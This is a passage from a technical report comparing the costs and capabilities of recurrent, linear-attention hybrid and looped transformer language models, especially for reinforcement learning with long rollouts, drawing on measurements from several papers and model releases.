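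0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25s ≤ 1

so s can be at most 2.5. If generation were free, the limit would be 4.

A better model could be worth the extra cost. Suppose recurrence lets a developer reach the same capability with 1/m of the training. The developer then at least breaks even if the relative cost is no more than m, which at r = 1 limits s to 4m − 1.5. That limit is 4.5 for m = 1.5 and 6.5 for m = 2, so the illustrative model would more than break even. At today's central share of 55%, m would have to be at least 3.14, mostly because of the cost of pretraining.

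Token-to-token designs that keep a KV cache don't save anything on generating each token, so c = 0.5 would have to come from rollouts half as long. Those rollouts would also take half as long to replay, so s would fall from 5 to 2.5 per task, exactly the break-even value at r = 1. The case for this kind of recurrence therefore depends heavily on whether hidden reasoning replaces written tokens.

Adding recurrence after pretraining removes most of the cost, but more reinforcement learning then raises the relative cost instead of lowering it. With p = 1, the relative cost rises from 1.31 to 1.63 as r goes from 50% to 100%, because reinforcement learning is the only part of training where recurrence is more expensive. Breaking even requires s to be at most 2.5, whatever the share of reinforcement learning. The growth of reinforcement learning, which the forecast gives as the reason developers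 will switch, therefore favors a converted model only if replay is already cheap enough to break even.

Coconut shows that this kind of conversion is possible, since it was made by fine-tuning an existing transformer to use hidden thoughts. But conversion adds to the cost of training. If it takes 5% as many tokens as pretraining, at five times the cost per token, p becomes 1.25 and the relative cost at r = 50% rises to 1.44.

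### Replaying many rollouts side by side

The best counterargument is that the trainer can replay rollouts in parallel. It can process the first token of every rollout together, then the second, and so on, using each read of the weights for all the rollouts.

Measurements by Oncescu and colleagues show how much this helps. They timed the forward pass of one layer on sequences of 512 tokens. Increasing the batch from 32 sequences to 512 raised the time from 39 to 82 milliseconds, so 16 times as much work took about twice as long. Doubling the batch from 1,024 to 2,048 sequences nearly doubled the time, from 134 to 241 milliseconds, so by then the chip was close to fully used.

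In the 70-billion-parameter example, reading the weights takes 23 of the 26 minutes of replay. Replaying 26 rollouts side by side cuts this to 53 seconds per rollout. But each rollout has its own cache, and reading it in both directions takes another 3.5 minutes. The total is about five times the transformer's 52 seconds, which happens to match the illustrative s = 5. A compressed cache like DeepSeek-V3's would reduce s to about 2, below the break-even point.

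These figures are rough and could be off in either direction. At the 10.5% utilisation that Chen and colleagues measured, the transformer would take two and a half minutes. But the replay estimate assumes that the recurrent model always gets the full memory bandwidth, and whatever lowers the transformer's utilisation would probably slow the replay too.

Oncescu and colleagues also found a way to read the cache less often, by using each stretch of cached keys and values for many later tokens at once. Memory traffic then grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. The method works because the queries in a layer don't depend on that layer's own recurrence, so they are all available in advance. As they point out, the method fails when a deep layer feeds back into a shallow one, as happens in the designs with the most room for hidden reasoning.

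Memory limits how many rollouts the trainer can replay together. The stored layer inputs for 26 rollouts take 4.5 TB, more than the combined memory of 55 H800s. Developers who run out of memory usually split a batch into parts, process them one after another and add the gradients. This doesn't help a recurrent model, because each part then has too few sequences to keep the chips busy. A mixture of experts makes this problem worse because, as with generation, it needs about thirty times as many rollouts to make full use of each read of the weights, so 26 would become nearly 800.

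Batch size is also limited, because past a certain point adding more text to an update hardly improves it. Oncescu and colleagues put this point at around 256,000 tokens for pretraining transformers with 150 to 300 million parameters, which is only two rollouts of 131,072 tokens. Reinforcement learning can probably use much larger batches, since each rollout provides only one reward, and SU-01 used 1,024 rollouts per step. A batch of that size would be enough for a dense model and barely enough for a large mixture of experts, provided the developer has the memory. Side-by-side replay therefore makes training expensive rather than impossible, and compact caches might bring the cost down to an acceptable level.

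### Solving for all the hidden states at once

Parallel solvers avoid the serial replay by correcting guesses at all the hidden states together. *A Unifying Framework for Parallelizing Sequential Models with Linear Dynamical Systems* (2025) writes one round of Newton's method, the standard version, as

new hₜ = f(old hₜ₋₁) + Jₜ × (new hₜ₋₁ − old hₜ₋₁)

where f also takes in the current token. The nonlinear function f and its derivatives Jₜ use only the old guesses, which the computer already has. The new states appear only in a linear update, so it can merge steps as it does for linear recurrence.

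The version by Danieli and colleagues computes its first guess by applying the network to each token as if the previous state were zero, and three rounds bring the error close to the limit of the computer's precision. The backward pass needs only one round of merging because the formula for δ is already linear. Their 7-billion-parameter models took 613 or 715 milliseconds per training step, depending on the type of cell, compared with 520 for a transformer, so p and s are about 1.2 to 1.4. The recurrent models also predicted text slightly better than the transformer.

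If such a model also halved the cost of generation, it would be cheaper than a transformer at today's share of reinforcement learning. So nonlinearity by itself doesn't make a recurrent model expensive to train. The savings come from simplifying the structure of the state. In the cheaper of the two cells, each number in the hidden state depends on its own previous value and the current token, but not on the other numbers. The numbers can mix only in the layers above, so a chain of reasoning that has to combine them at every step still needs one layer per step, as in a transformer.

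Without that restriction, training needs far more memory and compute. For a state of 8,192 numbers, Jₜ has 67 million entries and takes up 134 MB per token, or 18 TB for a long rollout. Merging two steps means multiplying two such matrices, which takes 1.1 trillion operations, about eight times as many as running a token through the 70-billion-parameter model, not counting attention. If the state passes through the whole stack of layers, just calculating Jₜ exactly could take thousands of passes per token.

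Several methods use approximations to reduce the resources needed. *Towards Scalable and Stable Parallelization of Nonlinear RNNs* (2024), a forerunner of Danieli and colleagues' work, keeps only the diagonal of each matrix, which leaves the network unchanged. Danieli and colleagues say this method needed extra measures to stay stable on one standard type of recurrent network. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) cuts the text into chunks, solves for the states within each chunk in parallel and passes the state from one chunk to the next in order. A rollout of 131,072 tokens would have 128 chunks of 1,024 tokens each.

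How many rounds a solver needs depends on what the network does with its state. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* shows that for predictable systems the number of sequential steps grows with the square of the logarithm of the text's length. For 131,072 tokens, that is on the order of 300 steps instead of 131,072. Roughly, a system is predictable if small errors in the state die out instead of growing. A model that explores a problem in its hidden state might well not be predictable, since a small difference early on could lead it to a different line of reasoning. Danieli and colleagues tested trained models on ordinary text, so their result of three rounds is weak evidence of how many such a model would need.

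### The trade-off between parallelism and expressive power

There are also theoretical reasons to doubt that a solver could handle every useful recurrence. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares architectures by the depth of the circuits that can simulate them, which sets the minimum time on ideal parallel hardware. For a text of n tokens, a transformer needs depth proportional to log n. Linear recurrence needs only about 3 times as much at lengths from 64,000 to a million tokens. Nonlinear recurrent networks probably need depth proportional to (log n)², which is 16 to 20 times a transformer's depth at these lengths, even if their numbers have limited precision. If the precision can grow faster with the length of the text, no power of log n is enough.

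These limits rest on standard but unproven assumptions in complexity theory, and they concern the hardest problems a network could represent. A network that never uses its full power may be much easier to parallelise. But Merrill and colleagues also found the difference in practice. When they trained small models to tell whether two points in a graph are connected, only the nonlinear recurrent networks did well. The more expressive linear designs also succeeded at multiplying a long series of matrices, while transformers and Mamba failed.

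Developers could compromise by using blockwise recurrence, which Mozer and colleagues describe. The model processes a block of tokens in parallel, then passes a state to the next block. With blocks of 64 tokens, the serial chain for a long rollout shrinks from 131,072 steps to 2,048. But when Huang and colleagues trained their model this way, most of the benefit disappeared. Their usual method lowered the prediction error from 0.767 to 0.754 bits per byte, while blocks of 64 only reached 0.765 and blocks of 256 brought no improvement. Their model was meant to pass information at every token, so a model designed around blocks might do better.

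### Linear recurrence and looped transformers

The cost model's results are very different for designs that can learn from a rollout in parallel. The table uses the same g and u as before. The training factors for the simplified nonlinear cell and Mamba-2, a linear-recurrence model, come from step times that Danieli and colleagues measured. All three factors for hidden feedback and two loops come from Huang and colleagues. The remaining values are assumptions: c = 0.5 for the simplified cell, c = 0.2 for linear recurrence, and no training penalty in the ideal case.

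| Design | p | c | s | Cost at r = 50% | At 90% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear recurrence, ideal | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Linear recurrence, Mamba-2 with 2.8 billion parameters | 1.47 | 0.2 | 1.47 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Simplified nonlinear cell, 7 billion parameters | 1.18 | 0.5 | 1.18 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Hidden feedback, approximate training | 2.96 | 1.09 | 2.96 | 2.26 | 1.70 | 1.56 |
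| Transformer with two loops | 2.24 | 2.27 | 2.24 | 2.25 | 2.26 | 2.26 |

The forecast's arithmetic holds for linear recurrence because learning stays parallel, generation becomes more efficient, and the gain grows with reinforcement learning's share of training. Badger notes that the same weights can run in a parallel form for training and a recurrent form for generation. In his tests, the two forms gave identical outputs, which avoids the mismatch that Huang and colleagues had to correct. The Mamba-2 figures come from texts of only 2,048 tokens, where attention takes little compute. At 131,072 tokens, attention accounts for more than half of the operations in the 70-billion-parameter example, so s could fall below 1 for a model without attention.

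Hidden feedback with approximate training takes more compute in all three parts, so it is worthwhile only if it produces a better model. In pretraining, the improvement roughly makes up for the extra training time. Huang and colleagues' larger recurrent model, trained on 40 tokens per parameter, reached 0.695 bits per byte. Each step took 2.96 times as long as a transformer's, so the transformer could have trained on 118 tokens per parameter in the same time. At 120, the transformer reached 0.694. The recurrent model did almost as well with a third of the text, which could matter if good text runs out. A better implementation might also reduce the slowdown from the measured factor of 2.96 to the theoretical factor of 2.

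Looping increases all three costs by about the same factor, so the share of reinforcement learning has almost no effect on the relative cost of looping. Generation could cost more on long rollouts because looping enlarges the KV cache. Developers can also add loops to a pretrained transformer by fine-tuning. Training with a second loop then costs about 1.63 times as much as training without looping at r = 50%, and more as the share of reinforcement learning rises.

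Looped models avoid the long replay but still have some difficulty learning from rewards. Williams (2026) reports that earlier attempts to improve their reasoning with reinforcement learning failed, and attributes this to methods such as GRPO giving credit only to the result of the last loop. Williams instead spreads the reward over all the loops. The trainer has to trace credit back through a few loops at each token, far fewer than the 131,072 steps of a long rollout.

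## Compare state-space and hybrid models with attention

Cost alone would justify switching from attention to linear recurrence. Several developers have switched, but almost always to hybrids, which keep some attention, and one large developer switched back. They kept or returned to attention because a recurrent model's memory has a fixed size, which limits how much it can hold.

### The gated delta rule

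Like ordinary attention, linear attention computes a key k and a value v for each token. It doesn't store them separately, though. It adds them all into one matrix S:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ

To look something up, the layer multiplies the matrix by a query, which gives Sₜᵀqₜ. Suppose the layer processes the sentence "The ferry leaves at noon" and stores "noon" under a key for the departure time. If the key has length one, a query equal to the key returns "noon" exactly. If a later sentence changes the departure to one o'clock, the layer adds the new value under the same key, and the same query then returns the sum of the two values.

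The delta rule erases the old value before it writes the new one:

Sₜ = (I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, and β, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old value to overwrite. The query returns only "one o'clock" when β = 1, and an even mixture of the old and new values when β = 0.5.

A gate α, also between 0 and 1, lets the layer forget things that nothing has overwritten:

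Sₜ = αₜ(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ

The gated delta rule multiplies the old memory by α at each token, so if α stays at 0.99, about 37% of an old memory is left after 100 tokens. Layers that use this rule are called Gated DeltaNet, and Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.8 have them (*Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models*, 2026). *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Moonshot layer with a more refined gate, called Kimi Delta Attention (KDA). KDA has a separate α for each of the 128 dimensions of a key, so one part of the memory can last for thousands of tokens while another clears quickly.

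Both α and β depend on the token, not on the state S, so the update is still linear in S and the trainer can merge steps as before.

### What a fixed state forgets

With plain linear attention, looking up item j returns

Sᵀkⱼ = vⱼ + Σ (kᵢ · kⱼ)vᵢ

where the sum runs over all the other items. This second term is interference. It disappears only if the keys are at right angles to each other, and a space of 128 dimensions has room for just 128 such keys. For random keys, n other items produce noise of roughly √(n/128) times the strength of the signal, so at 128 items the noise is as strong as the memory. The delta rule reduces interference but can't create more room.

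A model has many such matrices and can learn what to keep. But an agent that reads a large codebase can't predict which function name it will need 50,000 tokens later. Attention can retrieve the name then, because the KV cache still has an entry for every token.

Badger compared small models trained with equal compute. On a test of extracting facts from web pages, the transformer scored 21.1, Mamba 2.3 and Badger's own recurrent design 3.5. Yet Badger's design predicted Wikipedia text best of the three. Its accuracy at copying passages fell from over 90% to under 30% as the passages got longer.

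Adding a few attention layers recovers most of the recall that recurrent models lose. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) compared 72 models of 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters, covering six kinds of linear layer and five ratios of linear to attention layers. The ratio hardly affected how well the models predicted text, but recall improved substantially with more attention, especially once there were fewer than three linear layers for each attention layer. A developer who compares architectures by their pretraining loss could therefore miss the main weakness of recurrent models. The paper recommends three to six linear layers for each attention layer.

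*Kimi Linear* reports a similar experiment with KDA. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better:

| Linear layers per attention layer | Perplexity on held-out text |
|---|---|
| 0 (attention only) | 5.77 |
| 1 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 5.82 |

Moonshot chose three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer, and Qwen3.5-397B has the same ratio. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) describes two Ring models with ratios of four and seven to one. In its fitted curves, hybrids did better than pure attention, and the seven-to-one ratio did well at large compute budgets.

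### Quality at equal training compute

Comparing released models reveals little about attention, because the models also differ in data, size and training recipe. For example, Moonshot trained the released Kimi Linear on 5.7 trillion tokens, the same number as its earlier Moonlight, but it changed the attention and also made the mixture of experts sparser. An improvement over Moonlight could come from either change.

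Zhang and colleagues therefore trained three models on the same 1.4 trillion tokens for a controlled comparison. Each has 48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active. One uses attention throughout, with a compressed cache like DeepSeek-V3's. The other two have three linear layers for each attention layer, with Gated DeltaNet in one and KDA in the other. The long-context tests use texts of 128,000 tokens.

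| Test | Attention only | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, general knowledge, before fine-tuning | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| EvalPlus, code, before fine-tuning | 59.5 | 63.1 | 60.2 |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 20.6 | 21.1 | 21.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 25.1 | 25.4 | 26.0 |
| RULER, long-context retrieval | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
| LongBench V2, long-context questions | 36.1 | 32.6 | 35.0 |
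| Average of the long-context tests | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

On short texts, both hybrids do at least as well as attention on these tests, though the differences in mathematics and programming after fine-tuning are tiny. On long texts, the Gated DeltaNet hybrid does worse than attention, while Kimi Linear does better.

Part of Kimi Linear's lead comes from how it represents word order. Its attention layers receive no information about position, which only the KDA layers track. When Zhang and colleagues gave the attention layers the usual position signals, the long-context average fell to 51.8, slightly below the transformer's, so a fairly small design choice can reverse the ranking. The recurrent layers still contribute to the lead, because they allow the attention layers to work without position signals.

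Moonshot also trained series of smaller models to see how loss falls with compute. *Kimi 线性* (2026), a Chinese translation of the report, gives the fitted curves, with compute C in petaflop/s-days (8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations each):

attention only: loss = 2.3092 × C^(−0.0536)

Kimi Linear: loss = 2.2879 × C^(−0.0527)

In the tested range, the transformer needs about 1.16 times as much compute to reach the same loss, but its exponent is slightly larger, so its loss falls faster as compute increases. If the curves are taken literally, they cross at about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a fortieth of a 10²⁶-operation training run, and attention is better beyond that point.

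That crossing point is at 2,000 times the compute of the largest model in the series, and rounding in the exponents alone could move it by a factor of three. The comparison also put the hybrid at a disadvantage, because it used settings tuned for the transformer. So neither the curves nor the hybrid's 16% advantage in small models is a reason to expect either architecture to win at large scale.

### Why MiniMax went back to attention

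MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had already found that a hybrid could disappoint at large scale even if it looked fine at small scale. *MiniMax-01* (2025) describes experiments with a hybrid that uses ordinary attention in every eighth layer and lightning attention, a form of linear attention without the delta rule, in the rest. The company used this design for a large model and then for M1, its first reasoning model. It argued that linear attention, which is a form of recurrence, made long reasoning cheaper and therefore made reinforcement learning cheaper too.

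For its next model, M2, MiniMax returned to full attention in all 62 layers. Haohai Sun, the head of pretraining, explained the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, a blog post that Hugging Face's *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026) dates to October 2025. Sun wrote that the small hybrids had matched full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time, but at larger scale the hybrid had clear deficits in multi-hop reasoning, which requires connecting facts from several places. The team designed new tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up. But they didn't know whether those tests would still predict real performance in a larger model, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses.

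M1's linear attention was meant to make reinforcement learning cheaper, but it also caused serious problems with numerical precision during training. Linear attention is more sensitive to rounding than ordinary attention, probably because an error in a recurrent state carries over to later tokens, while an error in one cached key affects only that key.

Sun's remaining reasons concern software. Memory access limits the speed of many linear layers even in training, leaving much of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused. In theory, linear attention needs less computation than full attention beyond a few thousand tokens. To benefit from this in practice, MiniMax would have needed to store the state at low precision, make speculative decoding work, and support prefix caching, which reuses the processed beginning of a conversation. Sun thought all of these problems looked solvable.

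### Experiments with a different kind of hybrid

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) repeats these reasons and adds scores comparing full attention with sliding-window attention, in which most layers attend only to the most recent part of the text. The published tables contain no linear-attention model, although VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* calls the results definitive and says that they cover linear attention too.

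| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Finding common words, 32K tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Finding common words, 128K tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| Terminal-Bench, command-line tasks | 26.7 | 23.8 |
| τ²-Bench, telecom customer service | 32.5 | 21.0 |
| τ²-Bench, retail customer service | 62.3 | 67.5 |

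The drop at 128K could not have been predicted from the general-knowledge score or the 32K score. The hybrid usually did worse on agentic tasks, though it did better on retail service and one search benchmark. These are still the most useful agentic comparisons available, because the two models have the same scale and training recipe. They show that limiting what a model can look back at hurts most in the long tasks that agentic RL is meant to teach. A recurrent layer compresses earlier context instead of cutting it off, so its losses could be smaller or larger.

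MiniMax also made its sliding-window models by converting models it had pretrained with full attention. Sun suspects that the attention patterns for retrieval form early in pretraining and that later training can hardly change them. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) found that sliding-window hybrids match or beat full attention when each layer has an attention sink, which lets it learn to attend to nothing. Sun had said that sinks were not the cause of MiniMax's trouble. If both claims are right, the conversion is a likely cause.

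Converting models to linear layers has had similar results. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) reports that converted models usually recover their quality on short texts, but often remain worse at retrieval over long texts, and their performance on long reasoning typically collapses. The notable exception is Priming, a method that kept one attention layer for each linear one and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on another 150 billion tokens. That is nearly the compute-optimal amount for pretraining a model of that size, but less than 3% of what Moonshot used for the released Kimi Linear.

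Converting a pretrained transformer to a recurrent model with little compute damages its long reasoning, which reinforcement learning rollouts depend on. A developer who wants linear layers would therefore do better to include them from the start than to add recurrence just before reinforcement learning.

### Kimi K3 and MiniMax-M3

Moonshot has since used KDA in a mixture of experts with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, and a context window of a million tokens (*Kimi K3*, 2026). The model has 69 KDA layers and 24 attention layers, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*, so about three quarters of the layers that pass information between token positions are recurrent.

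K3 is strong at agentic work. In its July announcement, Kimi (2026) places it behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but ahead of the other models it tested. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, K3 scored 90.4 using its full context window, without summarising earlier text. That score would be surprising if hybrids had an unavoidable weakness at combining facts from long texts. Kimi also reports about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of Kimi K2, but that figure covers every change to the architecture, data and training recipe, so it doesn't measure KDA's contribution.

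Moonshot also had to solve prefix caching. At each turn, an agent sends its whole history again, and the server saves work by reusing what it has already processed. A transformer can cut its KV cache at any token, but with a recurrent state the server has to save copies at chosen points, as in speculative decoding. Moonshot wrote software for this and contributed it to vLLM, a widely used program for running models. More than 90% of the input in coding work now comes from the cache, at $0.30 per million tokens instead of $3.00. At exactly 90%, the average price is

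0.9 × $0.30 + 0.1 × $3.00 = $0.57

per million tokens, less than a fifth of the full price. Without prefix caching, a hybrid could easily cost more to run as an agent than a transformer, despite its smaller memory. Since engineers have also made speculative decoding work for linear recurrence, two of Sun's three software problems now have solutions.

MiniMax itself took a different approach in its M3 model, using sparse attention. According to company figures relayed by Hugging Face, with a text of a million tokens, M3 processes prompts in about a tenth of the time and generates text 15.6 times as fast. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which uses M3 as a baseline, ranks it first among open-weight models on a test of how well models avoid making up answers. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next combines the two approaches, with a component that selects which blocks of earlier text its attention layers use.

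MiniMax's move away from linear attention no longer shows that hybrids fail at scale. Its hybrid design may have been too weak, with only one attention layer in eight and no delta rule. In small tests by Zhang and colleagues, Mamba-2, which also lacks the delta rule, failed at reversing a sequence, recalling values by key and tracking the contents of several stacks. KDA did best on all three tasks. But MiniMax did not return to linear attention once better versions existed, which suggests that sparse attention meets much of the same need.

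K3 would count as a shift to linear recurrence if Moonshot were one of the three companies the forecast covers. Moonshot's motive also fits the argument. *Kimi Linear* attributes the design to the growing cost of generation, particularly in long agentic tasks and reinforcement learning. Moonshot surely also wanted to serve users more cheaply.

### Behaviour under reinforcement learning

Few experiments compare the designs during reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues trained Kimi Linear and the attention-only model on the same mathematics problems with the same algorithm and settings. The two started with similar accuracy, but Kimi Linear improved faster on the training problems, and the gap gradually widened over about 100 steps. It also improved more on two test sets, MATH 500 and AIME 2025.

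This is encouraging after M1's trouble with precision, though Moonshot faced a version of the same problem. The software that generates rollouts computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model on them, so the team limited the weight a mismatched token could have in an update.

It is less clear that recurrence caused the faster learning. Kimi Linear was already the better model after pretraining, and Shen and colleagues' chess experiments suggest that better pretraining makes later reinforcement learning more productive. A fairer test would start from two models with equal pretraining loss, even if one had needed more compute to reach it. The tasks were also limited to mathematics, with no tools and no long histories to search. K3 shows that agentic RL works on a hybrid at very large scale. codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports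 that Moonshot ran it in 51 million sandboxes. But Moonshot has no attention-only K3 to compare the hybrid with.

Badger tested the more direct claim that a recurrent model can use its speed to learn from more attempts. With equal compute, the recurrent model made 50 attempts at each question during training and the transformer made 5. After training, the recurrent model was slightly more accurate in a single attempt, and its answers stayed more varied. However, Badger also changed the training method for the recurrent model alone, by choosing a balanced set of successes and failures from its larger pool of attempts. The models were very small and answered short school-maths questions, where a poor memory for long texts does little harm.

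### Speed at the length of a real rollout

Headlines about hybrids usually quote their speed at a million tokens. For Kimi Linear the figure is about six times the speed of full attention, but it depends heavily on the conditions:

| Context length | Texts generated together | Kimi Linear's speed relative to full attention |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | Many | About the same |
| 128,000 tokens | Many | 4.0 times |
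| 1 million tokens | Many | 6.3 times |
| 1 million tokens | One | 2.2 times |

Most of the gain at a million tokens comes from fitting more texts into memory. The gain also depends on the baseline. Moonshot compared Kimi Linear with attention that already had a compressed cache, and the same model would have looked much faster against a baseline with a larger cache, so Kimi Linear's 6.3 can't be compared with MiniMax's 15.6.

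Rollouts in published runs often have a limit of around 128,000 tokens, and they spend most of their time well below it. Suppose a hybrid therefore generates twice as fast on average. With generation at 75% of reinforcement learning's hours, and reinforcement learning at 55% of all training hours, total training time becomes

0.45 + 0.55 × (0.75/2 + 0.25) ≈ 0.79

of the transformer's, if pretraining and learning take equally long in both. That is a saving of about a fifth. It would let a developer with a fixed budget train on 26% more compute, which on Moonshot's fitted curve for attention lowers the loss by a little over 1%. A hybrid that was even slightly worse at the same compute would lose the whole advantage, so it is easy to see how MiniMax and Moonshot could do similar sums and reach opposite decisions. Savings in serving users strengthen the case, and so would much longer rollouts.

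### The kinds of state a linear layer can't track

None of this gives the model much more room to reason in its hidden state. Suppose a text describes a ball under cup A and then a series of cup swaps. If A is swapped with B and then B with C, the ball ends up under C. If the swaps happen in the opposite order, it ends up under B. To track the ball, a recurrent model has to update its state in a way that depends on the order of the swaps.

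In Mamba-2, each token multiplies the old state by a single number. Multiplying by 0.9 and then 0.8 gives the same result as multiplying by 0.8 and then 0.9, so these factors can't represent the order of two swaps. Extra layers help with short sequences, but theorists have shown that no fixed number of layers is enough to track arbitrary reshuffles of five objects however long the sequence gets, if a standard assumption in complexity theory holds. Ordinary transformers have the same limit.

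The delta rule comes closer, because it multiplies the state by a matrix, and the order of matrices matters. For two cups, take the key k = (1, −1)/√2. Then

I − βkkᵀ = I − (β/2) × [1 −1; −1 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. At β = 2 this is [0 1; 1 0], which swaps the two cups exactly. At β = 1 every entry is one half, so the layer averages the cups and loses track of the ball. Kimi Linear computes β with a function whose output stays between 0 and 1, which rules out the exact swap.

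A simple remedy is to let β go up to 2, so that one update can perform one swap. An arbitrary reshuffle of five cups can need four swaps, so a layer might have to make several updates per token. Another option is to multiply the state by complex numbers, which can rotate it and so let the layer count in cycles. *Complex KDA* (2026) is about making Moonshot's layer more expressive. More expressive layers tend to be slower. Moonshot made KDA's core computation about twice as fast by restricting a more general form of the update.

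Even the stronger variants remain linear in their state, and they did worse than nonlinear networks on Merrill and colleagues' graph problem. A model can use its chain of thought to record where the ball is after each swap. A hybrid with a better update rule might skip some of these records and finish its rollouts sooner, but it would still have to write down intermediate results for long chains of arbitrary steps.

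## Judge whether looped transformers meet the same need

Linear recurrence reduces the compute needed for long rollouts but adds little to a model's ability to reason between tokens. Looping instead gives each token more hidden computation but keeps attention and its growing cache. OpenAI reportedly chose looping for Astra, so it matters whether reinforcement learning could have been the reason.

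### Eight layers that work like 132

*The Information* compared OpenAI's method to the one in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025). The model in that paper, Huginn, has 3.5 billion parameters and only eight layers. It predicts a token in four steps:

1. Two opening layers turn the text into vectors, e.
2. The model fills a state, s₀, with random noise.
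3. A block of four layers updates the state r times: sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁).
4. Two closing layers turn the final state into probabilities for the next token.

With r = 32, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The block receives e again on every pass, so the state can't drift away from the text. Starting from noise trains the model to reach the same result from any starting state, which helps keep the repetition stable.

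During training, Geiping and colleagues drew the number of loops at random for each sequence. The average was about 32, with most draws below it and a few far above. The finished model can therefore run with few loops or many, so a user can apply more computation to each token without retraining the model. They backpropagated through only the last eight loops, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of loops. Since a backward pass takes about twice the computation of a forward pass, this halves the computation needed to train the block at 32 loops, from 96 units to 32 + 16 = 48, where one unit is a forward pass through one loop. The opening layers still get a training signal, because their output enters each of those eight loops.

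All positions of a finished text still go through each loop together, so the longest chain is 132 layers, however long the text is. Looped transformers therefore have no pretraining handicap that reinforcement learning could shrink. In Huang and colleagues' measurements, pretraining, generation and learning each took about 2.25 times as much compute with a second loop. That loop would be worthwhile in reinforcement learning only if it cut the length of rollouts by more than half or made the model considerably better.

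### Loops against parameters

Looped models look impressive next to ordinary models of the same size. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known examples, two Ouro models trained on 7.7 trillion tokens with four loops. The smaller one, with 1.4 billion parameters, scored 82.4 on the MATH500 mathematics test, compared with 59.6 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. But four loops take about four times the computation of a single pass, and Ouro and Qwen3 were trained on different data.

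Huginn had the same advantage over its non-looped twin. After 180 billion tokens, Huginn solved 9% of the school-maths problems in GSM8K and the twin solved 2%, but Huginn used about nine times as much computation. OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion parameters, is a fairer comparison because the two models had used about the same training compute when each had seen 800 billion tokens. At that point, both scored about 28% on GSM8K, but OLMo 2 scored 59.5 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and Huginn scored 31.4. Differences in training data could explain some of that gap.

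Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, removed the difference in data. They trained a looped model and two ordinary ones on the same 310 billion tokens:

| Test | 1.4 billion parameters, no loops | 1.4 billion, three loops | 1.4 billion, four loops | 3.9 billion, no loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school maths | 69.1 | 81.6 | 83.3 | 82.8 |
| MATH, harder maths | 54.1 | 63.6 | 63.8 | 64.5 |
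| DROP, reading | 38.6 | 57.4 | 60.6 | 58.6 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 46.5 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 58.2 |
| HellaSwag, common sense | 57.3 | 58.9 | 59.3 | 67.9 |

With three loops, the small model needs as much computation per token as the large one and nearly matches it on mathematics and reading. It falls behind on knowledge and common sense, probably because storing facts takes parameters. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues found in small experiments that looped and ordinary models both stored about two bits of knowledge per parameter, but looped models were better at combining facts. The looped model also took 1.4 times as much compute to train as the 3.9-billion-parameter one, because it used four loops throughout training.

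A scaling law puts a number on this trade. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 models with one, two, four or eight loops, adjusting the number of stored layers so that every model ran 20 layers per token. They found that a looped model is worth an ordinary one with

N_once + r^φ × N_rec

parameters, where N_rec counts the parameters inside the loop and N_once the rest. If φ were 1, running a block twice would be as good as having two separate blocks. If φ were 0, the second run would add nothing. The fitted value was 0.46. A model with 410 million parameters and four loops therefore performed like one with 580 million, while costing as much to train as one with a billion.

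The exponent depends on the design. Passing several parallel streams of information between loops raised it to 0.65. Huginn's shortcut of sending gradients through only the last few loops lowered it to 0.38. The loss still improved, because the saved compute was used to train on more text. Schwethelm and colleagues used small models, but the gap didn't close in a check at about 20 times their largest regular budget.

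The results are better for mixtures of experts. In *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Loopie, a model with 20 billion parameters and two loops, beat an ordinary model with 30 billion parameters. Loopie trailed at first, took the lead after about 600 billion tokens, and was still ahead when the comparison ended at 800 billion. It runs each layer twice before moving to the next, while Huginn and Ouro run through a whole block of layers before repeating it.

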